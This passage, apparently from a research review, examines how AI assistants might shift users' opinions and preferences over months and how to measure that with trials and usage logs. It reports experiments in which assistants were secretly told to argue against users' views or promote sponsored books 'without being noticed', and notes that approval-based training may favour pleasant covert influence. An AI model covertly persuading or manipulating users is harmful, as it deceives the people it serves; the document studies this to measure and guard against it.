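With *h* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, the total peaks at 2.7*p* in the sixth week and then declines to 0.6*p* by week 26, so a six-week trial of this assistant would show a larger shift than a six-month trial. If the assistant's manner starts to irritate users, *p* could even become negative.

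The error can also go the other way. An assistant might push harder as it learns more about a user, or as she comes to trust it. She might also spend less time with people who would have pushed back, which would raise *r*.

To find out, researchers need to measure *p* and *r* separately in the same people. They could ask the same questions just before and just after each weekly session, and compare the answers with those of people who talk about something else. The shift in answers during a session estimates *p*, and the loss of that shift before the next session estimates *r*. If the shifts get smaller from week to week, people are habituating or their answers have less room to change.

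*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design. In the study, 770 Italian adults debated the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. But participants rated how much each conversation had changed their opinion, and people are poor judges of that. The study also had no control group of people who didn't debate a model, and only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset.

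### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to attend to an argument, but outside a study those people may never have the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested how much this matters by building their own chatbot platform, which 3,160 US voters used for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it.

The issue was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified assistant, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

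| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because it rarely happened. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform after five weeks. At that point, only a third of the group had seen one.

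The arguments also had less effect on the people who did receive them. Velez and colleagues estimate that the assistant moved those people by 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

But the tenfold difference exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by then. If 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, it would be down to about 0.14, roughly twice the effect on people who received hidden arguments. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was also 0.14. (Those people may differ from the rest, so that comparison isn't a randomised one.)

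Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations. However, each estimate had a standard error of almost 0.02, so a slow rise to 0.034 would have been very hard to detect. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant more openings heard more arguments (an average of 1.87 in the top third and 0.78 in the bottom third), but the measured effect on them was no larger. This estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect that grows in proportion to the number of arguments.

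The accumulation formula gives an idea of what would happen if the hidden persuasion continued. If the push is steady, a total of 0.034 after eight weeks means a weekly push of about 0.008 at *r* = 0.8, and the total would level off at 0.04. At *r* = 0.95, the weekly push would be 0.005 and the total would level off at 0.10. Both projections are small, but the push probably grew once the suggested topics appeared, and the upper end of the confidence interval is twice the estimate.

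Assistants may still be able to change what people want. Few conversations offer an opening for a political argument, which limited the effect in this trial, but warmth, encouragement and agreement can be part of almost every reply, whether the user is asking about a rash or a spreadsheet. For that kind of influence, the main unknown is how much each reply affects the user.

The trial also suggests what training on user reactions might select for. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had opened conversations with the hidden persuader and generated new replies using the open persuader's instructions. A reward model, used as a proxy for users' tastes, scored the hidden persuader's replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open persuader's. Users of the hidden persuader were also slightly less willing to keep using the platform than users of the unmodified assistant. Training for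 approval or retention would therefore tend to penalise open persuasion and, to a lesser extent, clumsy hidden persuasion, but it would not penalise changes in users that they find pleasant.

### Influence without open persuasion

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but most assistants are not instructed to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, voice conversations shifted opinions even without explicit instructions to persuade, and the size and direction of the shift depended on the stance the model took. Opinions in the control group barely changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two measurements.

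Writing assistants can influence people more subtly, without presenting an argument to them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, while views were balanced among people who wrote without an opinionated assistant.

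*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing, and suggestions in favour of it moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as far as one open conversation moved people on basic income. A list of the same arguments had less effect, so the information alone can't explain the shift. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions.

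The second experiment, on topics such as fracking and the death penalty, measured participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. Opinions shifted similarly, and warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shifts. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied being influenced, so asking users whether an assistant has changed them is unlikely to work.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 people. Writers often read suggestions before they had worked out what they thought, then developed the suggested ideas as their own. They may also have inferred their opinions from what they had just written. Tastes could change in a similar way. A user who sends a hundred warm, effusive emails drafted by her assistant may conclude that this is how she likes to write. None of these experiments tested whether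 the effect lasts or accumulates, although people who write with an assistant every day get far more exposure than one essay provides.

### From opinions to choices

Choices about what to buy, eat or give are closer to preferences than policy opinions are. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

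| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

A chatbot told to promote certain books nearly tripled the share of people who picked one of them, but it may not have changed their taste in books. It chose which titles to draw attention to and what to tell people about them. In a large catalogue, many books may suit a reader about equally well, so a small nudge can decide which one she picks.

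To see how much people valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a promoting chatbot. So most people who had turned down the dollar still wanted their book after the disclosure. To test whether their preferences had changed, researchers could have them choose again a month later, using a neutral search engine, and check whether they still chose similar books.

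Research on diet comes closer to separating wants from beliefs. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) built a counselling chatbot for people with mixed feelings about changing what they eat. After talking with it, participants were more inclined to change their diet straight away, but their knowledge and perceptions hadn't changed, so new information seems an unlikely cause. However, they already had some desire to change, and the conversation may have led them to act on it.

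Only a few of these studies checked whether such changes last. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and raised donations by 21 pence on average. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgements were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people, mostly in their early twenties, took part in the follow-up. The value of *r* is still unknown for tastes in products, food or styles of reply.

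### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

We can check these projections against social media, because people see their feeds every day for far longer than any persuasion experiment lasts. Before the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they report that people spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts. After three months, however, political polarisation and other key attitudes hadn't changed significantly, so multiplying a one-day effect by the number of days would have greatly overestimated the change.

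But the people in that trial had already used algorithmic feeds for years, so the trial, like an abstention experiment, could detect only effects that reverse within three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 that switched users in both directions. Switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching people the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. In terms of the formula, the feed had raised its own *r* by changing what people would see later. An assistant could do the same if it saved a user's supposed tastes in its memory and kept catering to them after its original influence had ended.

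## Reading usage logs when the users and the model keep changing

An assistant's usage logs can cover millions of people for years, far more than any trial or persuasion experiment. But users come and go and the model keeps changing, so a trend in the logs may not reflect a change in any individual.

### What logs contain and what they lack

A typical log holds the text of each message and reply, the time, the model version, an identifier for the user, and any ratings, such as thumbs or hearts. Reading logs is a better way to find out how people use an assistant than asking them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 52 people's chat histories with what they had said about their use of AI. Only 12 had correctly named the kind of personal request they made most often.

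A log doesn't show what a user did with the assistant's advice, what she asked other assistants, why she stopped, or what she would have wanted if she had never started. OpenAI's researchers face the same limits. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) note that the company didn't collect basic facts such as users' gender or earlier experience with AI. When some users' conversations became more emotional, the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the model or something in the users' lives.

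### Date, joining date and tenure

An investigator studying how months of use affect people needs to look at *tenure*, the time since a person began using the assistant. The calendar date also matters because models change, and the joining date matters because early adopters differ from later users. Tenure equals the calendar date minus the joining date, so any two of these determine the third.

Suppose an assistant has these approval rates:

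| Joined in | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| February | – | 62% | 64% |
| March | – | – | 64% |

The model may have improved by 2 points a month while the users stayed the same. Or the model may have stayed the same, while each month of use made people 2 points more approving and each month's newcomers arrived 2 points more approving than the last. Both explanations fit every figure in the table, and further months of the same pattern wouldn't help. With time measured in months, the general form is:

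approval = constant + *a* × date + *b* × joining date + *c* × tenure

Adding any number to *a* and subtracting it from both *b* and *c* leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, the table fits *a* = 2 with *b* = *c* = 0, *a* = 0 with *b* = *c* = 2, and *a* = −1 with *b* = *c* = 3. In the last case, the model is getting worse.

Logs can still measure some combinations:

- Following the same people over time measures *a* + *c*.
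- Comparing each month's newcomers with the previous month's measures *a* + *b*.
- Comparing long-standing users with new ones on the same day measures *c* − *b*. Anthropic's comparison of people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else was of this kind.

None of these measures *c* alone. A gradual shift in preferences would appear in *c*, together with user learning. Isolating *c* requires an assumption or outside information. For example, the investigator could assume that people who joined a few weeks apart are alike, so that *b* is zero. But their tenures then differ by only a few weeks, so any effect will be small and hard to detect.

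Model releases help separate the model's effect from the effect of users' tenure because they are sudden. If approval jumps by 5 points on the day a new model arrives, regardless of when users joined, tenure can't be the cause, since everyone's tenure has grown by only a day. But the jump doesn't measure slower changes between releases, some of which may come from small updates that the company never announces. A developer can measure the model's effect better by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old model for a few months, or by running the same saved requests through both models.

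Bends in a trend are also easier to interpret than straight lines. If approval climbs for the first three months after people join and then levels off, regardless of which month they joined, the levelling off must come from tenure. The data could still include a steady trend of unknown size.

### New arrivals at Bing Copilot

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. To find new users, they excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from the remaining users. Separately, they collected the full histories of 11,905 people, with about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49 and another 250 for 50 or more.

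In the daily samples, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of requests, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals changed much less. Their sentences grew 6–10% longer over their time with Copilot, about a third of the change in the population. The number of messages per conversation rose by about half in the population but fell among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days.

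This looks like a *composition effect*, a change in an average caused by changes in who is in the group rather than changes in its members. To check, Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who had used Copilot on only one to four days by when they started. Those who started later showed the same trends as the population, so new arrivals seem to account for much of the change.

The sampling could have exaggerated both results. On 1 April, the daily sample contained only people with no recent history, but by September it also contained those who had stayed. Frequent users wrote longer sentences from the start, so the average would rise as they accumulated in the sample, even if every month's newcomers were alike. In the check on starting dates, someone who started in late September could be active on only a few days before the data ended, so some future regulars counted as light users. That would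 make late starters look more like frequent users than they were.

In the formula, *a* + *b* was large and *a* + *c* was small, so joining later was associated with a real difference between users on the same date. Tenure may still have had an effect, since changes to Copilot could have cancelled it out.

Hicke and Tomlinson also analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Individual users again usually changed less than the population did. However, Hicke and Tomlinson checked users' starting dates only for Copilot, so it is unknown whether newcomers also drove the trends in WildChat.

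### How quickly people settle into a way of asking

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through 139,535 conversations. They separated what each opening message asked for from the wording around it. In "Please could you write a cover letter", the request is "write a cover letter" and the wording is "Please could you". They used a language model to turn each part into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers, and counted a part as a new type if it was different enough from everything the user had sent before.

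These are the averages from the paper's fitted curves, for people with at least ten conversations spread over at least 15 days:

| Conversations so far | Types of request | Types of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Users kept bringing new tasks, but each soon settled into a few ways of asking. These differed between users, since the distance between different users' wording showed no similar decline.

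Each user's successive messages also became more alike over time. Changes in which users remained could have produced that pattern too, because the figure for the twentieth conversation includes only people who had at least 20. To test whether order mattered, Zhu and colleagues shuffled each person's conversations at random and repeated the analysis. The shuffled data had the same people at every point but showed hardly any of the trend, so departures can't explain it. Other log studies could add this check with very little extra work.

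People whose first five messages were more varied in wording tended to stay longer. On the paper's scale, each 0.01 increase in the average distance between those messages went with about 6% more days of use. The users still active after several months therefore differed from the rest from the start.

Wording can also seem to change when only the mix of requests has changed. People's wording was most distinctive when they wanted emotional support, so a user who starts asking for it more often will appear to write differently, even if she words each kind of request exactly as before.

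WildChat also allows a rough test of how a model release affects what users write. After GPT-4 became available alongside GPT-3.5, 246 users switched to it and had more than three conversations with each model. Their last few GPT-3.5 messages were very similar to each other, but their first GPT-4 messages were much less similar to those. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration. The users chose when to switch, though, perhaps because they had a new kind of task. The comparison across the switch also covers a longer stretch of each user's history, and messages further apart tend to differ more. Comparing two adjacent blocks of GPT-3.5 messages in the same way would show how much of the difference was unrelated to the new model.

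Preference shifts are harder to find in logs when users settle quickly. If an assistant influences people mostly in their first week, they will look stable in later data, and the influence will look like a difference between people who joined at different times. Habit can also hide a change, since people may keep asking in the same way after they have come to want a different answer.

### Handing personal judgements to an assistant

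*LLMs as Oracles* comes closer to studying preferences, because it examines what people want the assistant to do for them. Cheng and colleagues call a request *oracular* if the user asks the assistant to supply a judgement, decision, interpretation or personal message. "Should I forgive my brother?" is oracular, unlike "What might I consider before deciding?" They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort messages into four oracular roles, four alternative roles and a category for everything else.

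In WildChat, the oracular share of personal requests didn't change significantly between April 2023 and May 2024. Two of the four roles, interpreter of people's behaviour and judge of right and wrong, did grow. The overall share also rose significantly when the researchers excluded requests to write or edit personal messages. These figures are averages over whoever used the service each month, so a change in users could explain these results.

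The donated histories are more informative. The 52 donors had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026, and the oracular share of their personal requests rose steadily. That overall trend is almost useless by itself, because the first three months contain 82 messages from 3 people and the last three contain 23,714 from all 52. So Cheng and colleagues gave each donor a separate baseline and measured only changes within people:

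log odds that a personal request is oracular = donor's baseline + *β* × years

The odds rose by 40% a year (95% confidence interval 20% to 63%), enough to take someone from 50% to 58% in a year. Donors joining the data at different times can't produce this result.

Selection could still produce part of it, because the researchers recruited people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters at the time of the study. For example, a group of 100 people might have taken 40% of their personal questions to AI in 2024. By 2026, half have moved up to 50% and half down to 30%, so the average is still 40%. If 30 of those who moved up but only 10 of those who moved down still use AI enough to qualify for the study, the participants will average 45%. Their individual histories are accurate, but together they show a 5-point rise that didn't happen in the full group. Separate baselines don't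 remove this bias. To avoid it, researchers would have to recruit people by their use in 2024, including those who have since stopped using AI.

The result also depends on the denominator. Donors' total messages roughly doubled each year and their oracular messages grew slightly faster, but the oracular share of all their messages didn't change significantly. One reason is that requests to write personal messages became much less common. Without the writing roles, the odds that a given message was oracular rose by 30% a year.

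Even a real rise within people measures *a* + *c*, the effect of using an assistant for longer plus the effect of better models. Cheng and colleagues say that they can't fully separate changes in users from changes in models. They also found that a model's behaviour affects how people ask. In the three-week trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant and 5.5% to the challenging one were oracular, compared with 4.4% to the neutral one. The trends over the three weeks didn't differ between the groups. A new model could therefore raise the share of such requests as soon as people begin using it, without influencing them over months.

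So the arrival of different people in the data doesn't explain the rise among donors. Recruitment, better models and growing trust could each explain some of it. Only a rise that remained after accounting for these would be evidence that people had come to prefer having someone else decide.

### Three months of heavy voice use

In OpenAI's analysis, Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode over three months from late 2024. They used automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues in the conversations, such as a user seeking comfort or the assistant using a pet name. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with a given cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones.

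The flat and falling lines are less reassuring than they seem. The researchers began following each person on a day when she was among the 1,000 heaviest voice users. Such days may come during a crisis, so regression to the mean could hide a slow rise in emotional use. The researchers acknowledge that their selection method may have biased the results. Starting the analysis a few weeks after each person qualified would reduce the problem.

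The rising lines are also hard to interpret because chance alone can produce them. Suppose someone has three conversations a day, each with a constant 20% chance of containing the cue. Over 14 days, her fitted line would typically rise or fall by about 20 percentage points, and about one such user in six would appear to rise by more than that. An investigator could fit separate lines to each person's odd and even days. If the same people rise in both, chance is an unlikely explanation.

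### Who counts as a user, and who rates

All these analyses depend on knowing which messages come from the same person. Microsoft linked Copilot conversations through account logins and cookies. WildChat has only scrambled internet addresses. A person's address can change when they move between home and work, and several people can share one. After Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that looked shared, the data had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address.

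When logs identify users by IP address, an experienced user whose address changes looks like one user leaving and a new one arriving. If 30% of apparent newcomers are experienced users, a true gap of 10 points between the two groups is measured as 7. Some logged use also appears to be automated. Among WildChat conversations, 39% opened with a long block of text shared with at least 99 others. Most of the templates that appeared most often arrived in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson cut off their main analysis at that point.

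Users rate only a tiny fraction of replies, so a change in who rates can create another composition effect. Suppose half of an assistant's users approve of 80% of replies and the other half approve of 48%. If both halves rate equally often, measured approval is 64%. If the happier half starts rating twice as often, it rises to 69%, even though no one's opinion has changed.

Calculating each person's approval rate and then averaging across people removes this error if everyone rates enough replies. It doesn't help if people change which replies they rate, for example by starting to rate only the ones that delight them. The best solution is to ask a random sample of users to rate randomly chosen replies, and to record who refuses.

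### Classifiers and privacy

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so log studies rely on classifiers, whose errors can create false trends. Suppose 10% of messages are requests for reassurance, and a classifier catches 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of other messages, the measured share will be 12.5%. If people's language changes so that the classifier wrongly flags 8% of other messages, the measured share will rise to 15.2%, although the true share is still 10%.

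Running one frozen version of the classifier over the whole period avoids sudden breaks in the results when a developer updates it. But that version may make more mistakes on newer messages, so people should check samples from every period. Cheng and colleagues had two experts check 219 messages, chosen to cover the different roles. Of the 30 messages labelled "interpreter", the role that grew fastest among donors, one expert agreed with only 9 labels and the other with 14. Many of the mislabelled messages belonged in another oracular role, which matters less for the overall trend. But 6 or 7 of the 30 weren't requests for personal judgement or help, and such errors could become more common if people talk more about relationships.

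Some labels are hard even for people to assign. Hicke and Tomlinson each judged whether the assistant had completed the user's task, and they agreed on only 62% of conversations. Many of the disagreements were over messages such as "Hi", which contain no task to complete. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat a rise in task completion mainly as a sign that users brought more concrete tasks.

Longer conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flag is enough to mark a conversation, it will wrongly mark about 10% of ten-message conversations and 39% of fifty-message ones. Phang and colleagues warned of this bias and corrected for it in a check on their 28-day trial. The correction somewhat lowered the highest scores, which were among the people who used ChatGPT most, but the overall pattern was similar.

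Privacy protections make such errors harder to find. At OpenAI, classifiers processed the voice users' conversations without any person reading them, and the researchers kept only the labels. Donors to *LLMs as Oracles* uploaded their histories to a tool that sent the text to Gemini for labelling, then shared a file of labels and dates with the researchers. These protections are sensible for people's most private questions, but they mean the researchers can't look up a surprising conversation to check its label, or relabel old messages when a better classifier appears. Reading some chats from a smaller group of volunteers can help, although people who agree to this may use assistants differently from other users.

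### Solving the 60-to-70% case

The invented company in the opening example saw approval rise from 60% in month 1 to 70% in month 6. Suppose it asked users to rate randomly chosen replies, so that changes in who rates can't explain the rise. It can then divide the 10 points into steps:

| What people rate | Approval | Increase | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 replies, all members | 60% | – | – |
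| Month 1 replies, only members who stayed | 64% | 4 | Departures |
| Old requests rerun on the new model | 65% | 1 | Better model |
| New requests on the new model | 68% | 3 | Better requests |
| The same replies, rated by the members themselves in month 6 | 70% | 2 | Possibly changed standards or preferences |

The company can get the 64% from its logs. If 600 of the 1,000 members stayed, the 400 who left must have approved of only 54% in month 1, since 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 54 = 60.

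The next two rows are harder to fill in because they need ratings by the standards members had in month 1. The company could recruit people who have never used the assistant, match them to the members who stayed, and check that they approve of 64% of the original month 1 replies. These raters would then judge the new model's replies to both the old and the new requests. They may still miss things only the member knows, such as whether the advice suited her family. It is safest to rerun only opening requests, because later messages in each conversation responded to the old model's replies.

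*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that used this method with 1,893 people. Participants tried to recreate a picture with either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, both OpenAI image generators, and those with DALL-E 3 got closer. When the researchers reran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. They attributed the other 49% to people adapting their prompts to the better model. Image similarity is easier to score than approval, because a computer can measure it by a standard that doesn't drift.

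The experiment also included a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote people's prompts without telling them, and this rewriting cancelled 58% of the newer model's advantage. An investigator who reruns requests therefore needs to know both what the user typed and what the model received.

The split depends on which change comes first. In the table, the company changes the model and then the requests. It could instead start by running the new requests on the old model. Suppose those replies get 65%, because the new requests need abilities that the old model lacked. Better requests would then explain 1 point and the better model 3, the reverse of the first split. Both calculations are correct, because part of the improvement requires the new model and the new requests together. The company can report both splits, or average them and attribute 2 points to each change.

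The last 2 points can depend on the order too. If the members who stayed had rated their month 1 replies again in month 6, the change might have been 1 point or 3 points. But departures have to come first, because the people who left gave no ratings in month 6.

Chance could also easily produce a remainder this small. Even if every rating came from a different person, the company would need about 17,000 ratings from members and as many from the matched raters to reduce the standard error to half a point. With 600 from each, the standard error would be about 2.7 points, which is larger than the remainder. Even if the 2 points are real, they could reflect new beliefs about the assistant. Only further tests on the same people can rule that out.

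## Separating changed preferences from user learning

The 2 points left over in that calculation could reflect changed beliefs, rating standards or preferences. An investigator who studies assistants needs methods from two groups. Companies that run online experiments have good ways of measuring whether months of exposure have changed their users at all, and economists who study shopping have worked on the harder question of what kind of change it was.

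*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) uses "user learning" for any change in how people respond to a product over time, including changes in their "inherent propensity to click on or interact with ads". This includes both someone who has found out that the ads are poor and someone who has come to dislike ads. Below, *behaviour change* refers to all such changes, and *user learning* refers only to a gain in knowledge or skill.

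### Google's common test period

Google wanted to know whether the ads on its search pages made people more or less willing to click on ads months later. An ordinary experiment couldn't answer this. If group B sees more ads than group A for three months, B's clicks will differ both because the pages differ and because the people have changed. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the effect of the pages is often much larger and varies with the seasons and with other updates to the system. They tried to correct for this variation with statistical models and found it practically impossible.

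They changed the design instead:

1. Both groups get the same system for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. For several months, group A keeps the usual system and group B gets the new one.
3. Both groups get the same system again, in a common test period.

The third step takes months to produce results, so the team added a comparison group, drawn anew each day from a large pool of people who normally had the usual system. These people got the new system for that day only. On any given day, the team could therefore compare people who had used the new system for weeks with people who had hardly seen it. The difference in their clicks showed how much the first group had changed by then.

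Suppose that three months into a trial, people with a pleasing assistant approve of 74% of its replies and people with a neutral one approve of 66%. When people who normally have the neutral assistant get the pleasing one for a day, they approve of 71%. The replies therefore account for 5 points of the 8-point gap, and three months of exposure to the pleasing assistant accounts for the other 3.

In ten of Google's experiments, people's willingness to click on ads changed quickly at first and then levelled off. The quality of the ads they had already seen predicted whether it rose or fell. This looks more like people learning whether ads are worth clicking than like a change of taste, but click data alone can't confirm this.

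Assistants create two problems that search ads don't. Many assistants save notes about their users, so the investigator has to clear these notes before giving everyone the same model in step 3. Otherwise, a user whose notes record that she likes encouragement will go on getting it. People may also notice at once that their assistant sounds different. Their surprise would then look like a lack of exposure, so it may be better to draw the comparison group weekly and ignore the first day or two.

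### Microsoft's shortcut

Daily redrawing requires changes to a company's experiment software. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, avoid this by looking at how the gap between two ordinary groups changes, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

behaviour change by week *t* = (B in week *t* − B in week 1) − (A in week *t* − A in week 1)

If approval rises from 70% to 76% in group B and from 65% to 68% in group A, the estimated behaviour change is 3 points. Subtracting group A's rise from group B's removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the time of year.

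Sadeghi and colleagues' method needs only two groups, and it removes much of the noise by following the same people over time. They tested it in a simulated 14-day experiment in which the new system's effect faded at a rate of 0.33 a day. The method estimated a rate of 0.34, with a standard error of 0.05. A version of Google's design, which had to split the same users into 14 groups, estimated 0.58, with a standard error of 2.1.

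But difference-in-differences assumes the system's direct effect stays the same. If the company improves assistant B in March, the formula counts the improvement as a change in B's users. Google's daily comparison doesn't have this problem, because both groups get the improved version. The formula also misses any change that happens in week 1. In the three-week sycophancy trial, the difference in whom people preferred to ask for advice appeared early and then held steady, so this estimator might have shown no effect.

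A Microsoft experiment shows how behaviour can change while preferences stay the same. On msn.com, the company replaced a button that led to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think that people kept clicking because they expected the old page, and stopped when they learned that the button had changed. If so, neither the early clicks nor the later drop shows how much people liked the new button.

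### Combining people who join at different times

In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) point out that both methods waste data. Google's uses each newly exposed group only once, and Microsoft's leaves out everyone who enters after the first day. Their alternative compares experienced users with new ones on every available date, then averages the comparisons that involve the same length of exposure, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

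They tested it by adding artificial effects to click records from 41,768 people. Their 95% confidence intervals averaged 0.38 wide, compared with 0.76 for Google's method and 1.08 for Microsoft's. Microsoft's method probably did worse here than in its own simulation because people entered gradually, so few were present from the start. The average error in the predicted long-term effect improved much less, to 0.13 from 0.15 for Google's method and 0.16 for Microsoft's.

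Comparing experienced users with new ones on the same date assumes that people who join later resemble those who joined earlier, as it does with usage logs. Simionato and colleagues assigned entry dates at random in their simulations, so the assumption held. An investigator can do the same by randomizing when each person gets the new assistant.

The same paper shows how harm can be hidden when users leave. In a second set of simulations, a video service put ads between its videos. Clicks on ads rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the effect on people who stayed then faded to almost nothing (0.02). A company looking at these two figures might conclude that the ads did no damage. But more people had left, and the expected total of future clicks fell by 0.70 per user. A common test period also misses this kind of harm if it includes only people who are still active.

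### How long the exposure should last

Most companies' experiments are too short to find slow changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said typical experiments last three days to three months. They agreed that effects often change in size later but rarely change direction. On social media, the effect of a new ranking system on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If a shift in preferences grew at that speed, a six-month trial would capture 98% of it. Other effects grow more slowly. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year.

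The experts' exceptions include changes to the quality of content, which may be the best guide to the effects of flattery. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. An assistant that flatters could likewise look good after a month but bad after two years.

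*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) predicts an experiment's long-term effect, without waiting for it, from the experiment's early results and a large store of completed experiments. Using this method for preference shifts would require many long trials that measured preferences, but so far only a few trials exist, and they lasted weeks. Predicting from ordinary usage data is also risky. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora in which such methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes in the wrong direction.

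### Loyalty to margarine and orange juice

A household that buys the same margarine every week may always have preferred it, or buying it once may have made the household more likely to buy it again. Economists call lasting differences between people *heterogeneity* and the effect of past choices on present ones *state dependence*. The same distinction applies to a user who keeps choosing encouraging replies. She may have liked them before she ever used an assistant, or receiving them may have given her a taste for them.

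Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, studied purchases in a Midwestern US city between 1993 and 1995, using 429 households for margarine and 355 for orange juice. In their model, each brand has a value to the household on each shopping trip:

value = lasting taste for the brand + effect of its price + loyalty bonus if the household bought it last time + chance

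Temporary discounts make it possible to estimate the bonus, because they tempt people to buy brands they would normally pass over. If only lasting tastes mattered, those people would go back to their favourites once the discount ended. Many didn't. After buying Minute Maid juice on discount, households bought the brand again 74% of the time, although it made up only 43% of all purchases. Those who take up a Minute Maid discount may like the brand more than most people do, so the researchers allowed for very varied tastes in their model. They still found a loyalty bonus, and then tested other explanations for it:

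- *Unmeasured tastes.* If the bonus only reflected tastes that the model had missed, the order of purchases wouldn't matter. When the researchers shuffled each household's shopping trips, the evidence for the bonus disappeared.
- *Passing moods.* A household might want one brand for a few weeks and then another. But the bonus was about as large when a discount had prompted the previous purchase, and discounts don't follow a household's moods.
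- *The effort of looking.* People may repeat a purchase to save time. In that case, a display that draws attention to a rival brand should weaken loyalty, and in the orange juice data it didn't.
- *Learning.* If people stuck with a brand because they were unsure about the others, their loyalty should have weakened with experience. It stayed much the same as purchases accumulated.

For the median household, the bonus was worth 28% of the price of margarine and 21% of the price of orange juice. So past choices can substantially affect later ones even when learning seems to play little part.

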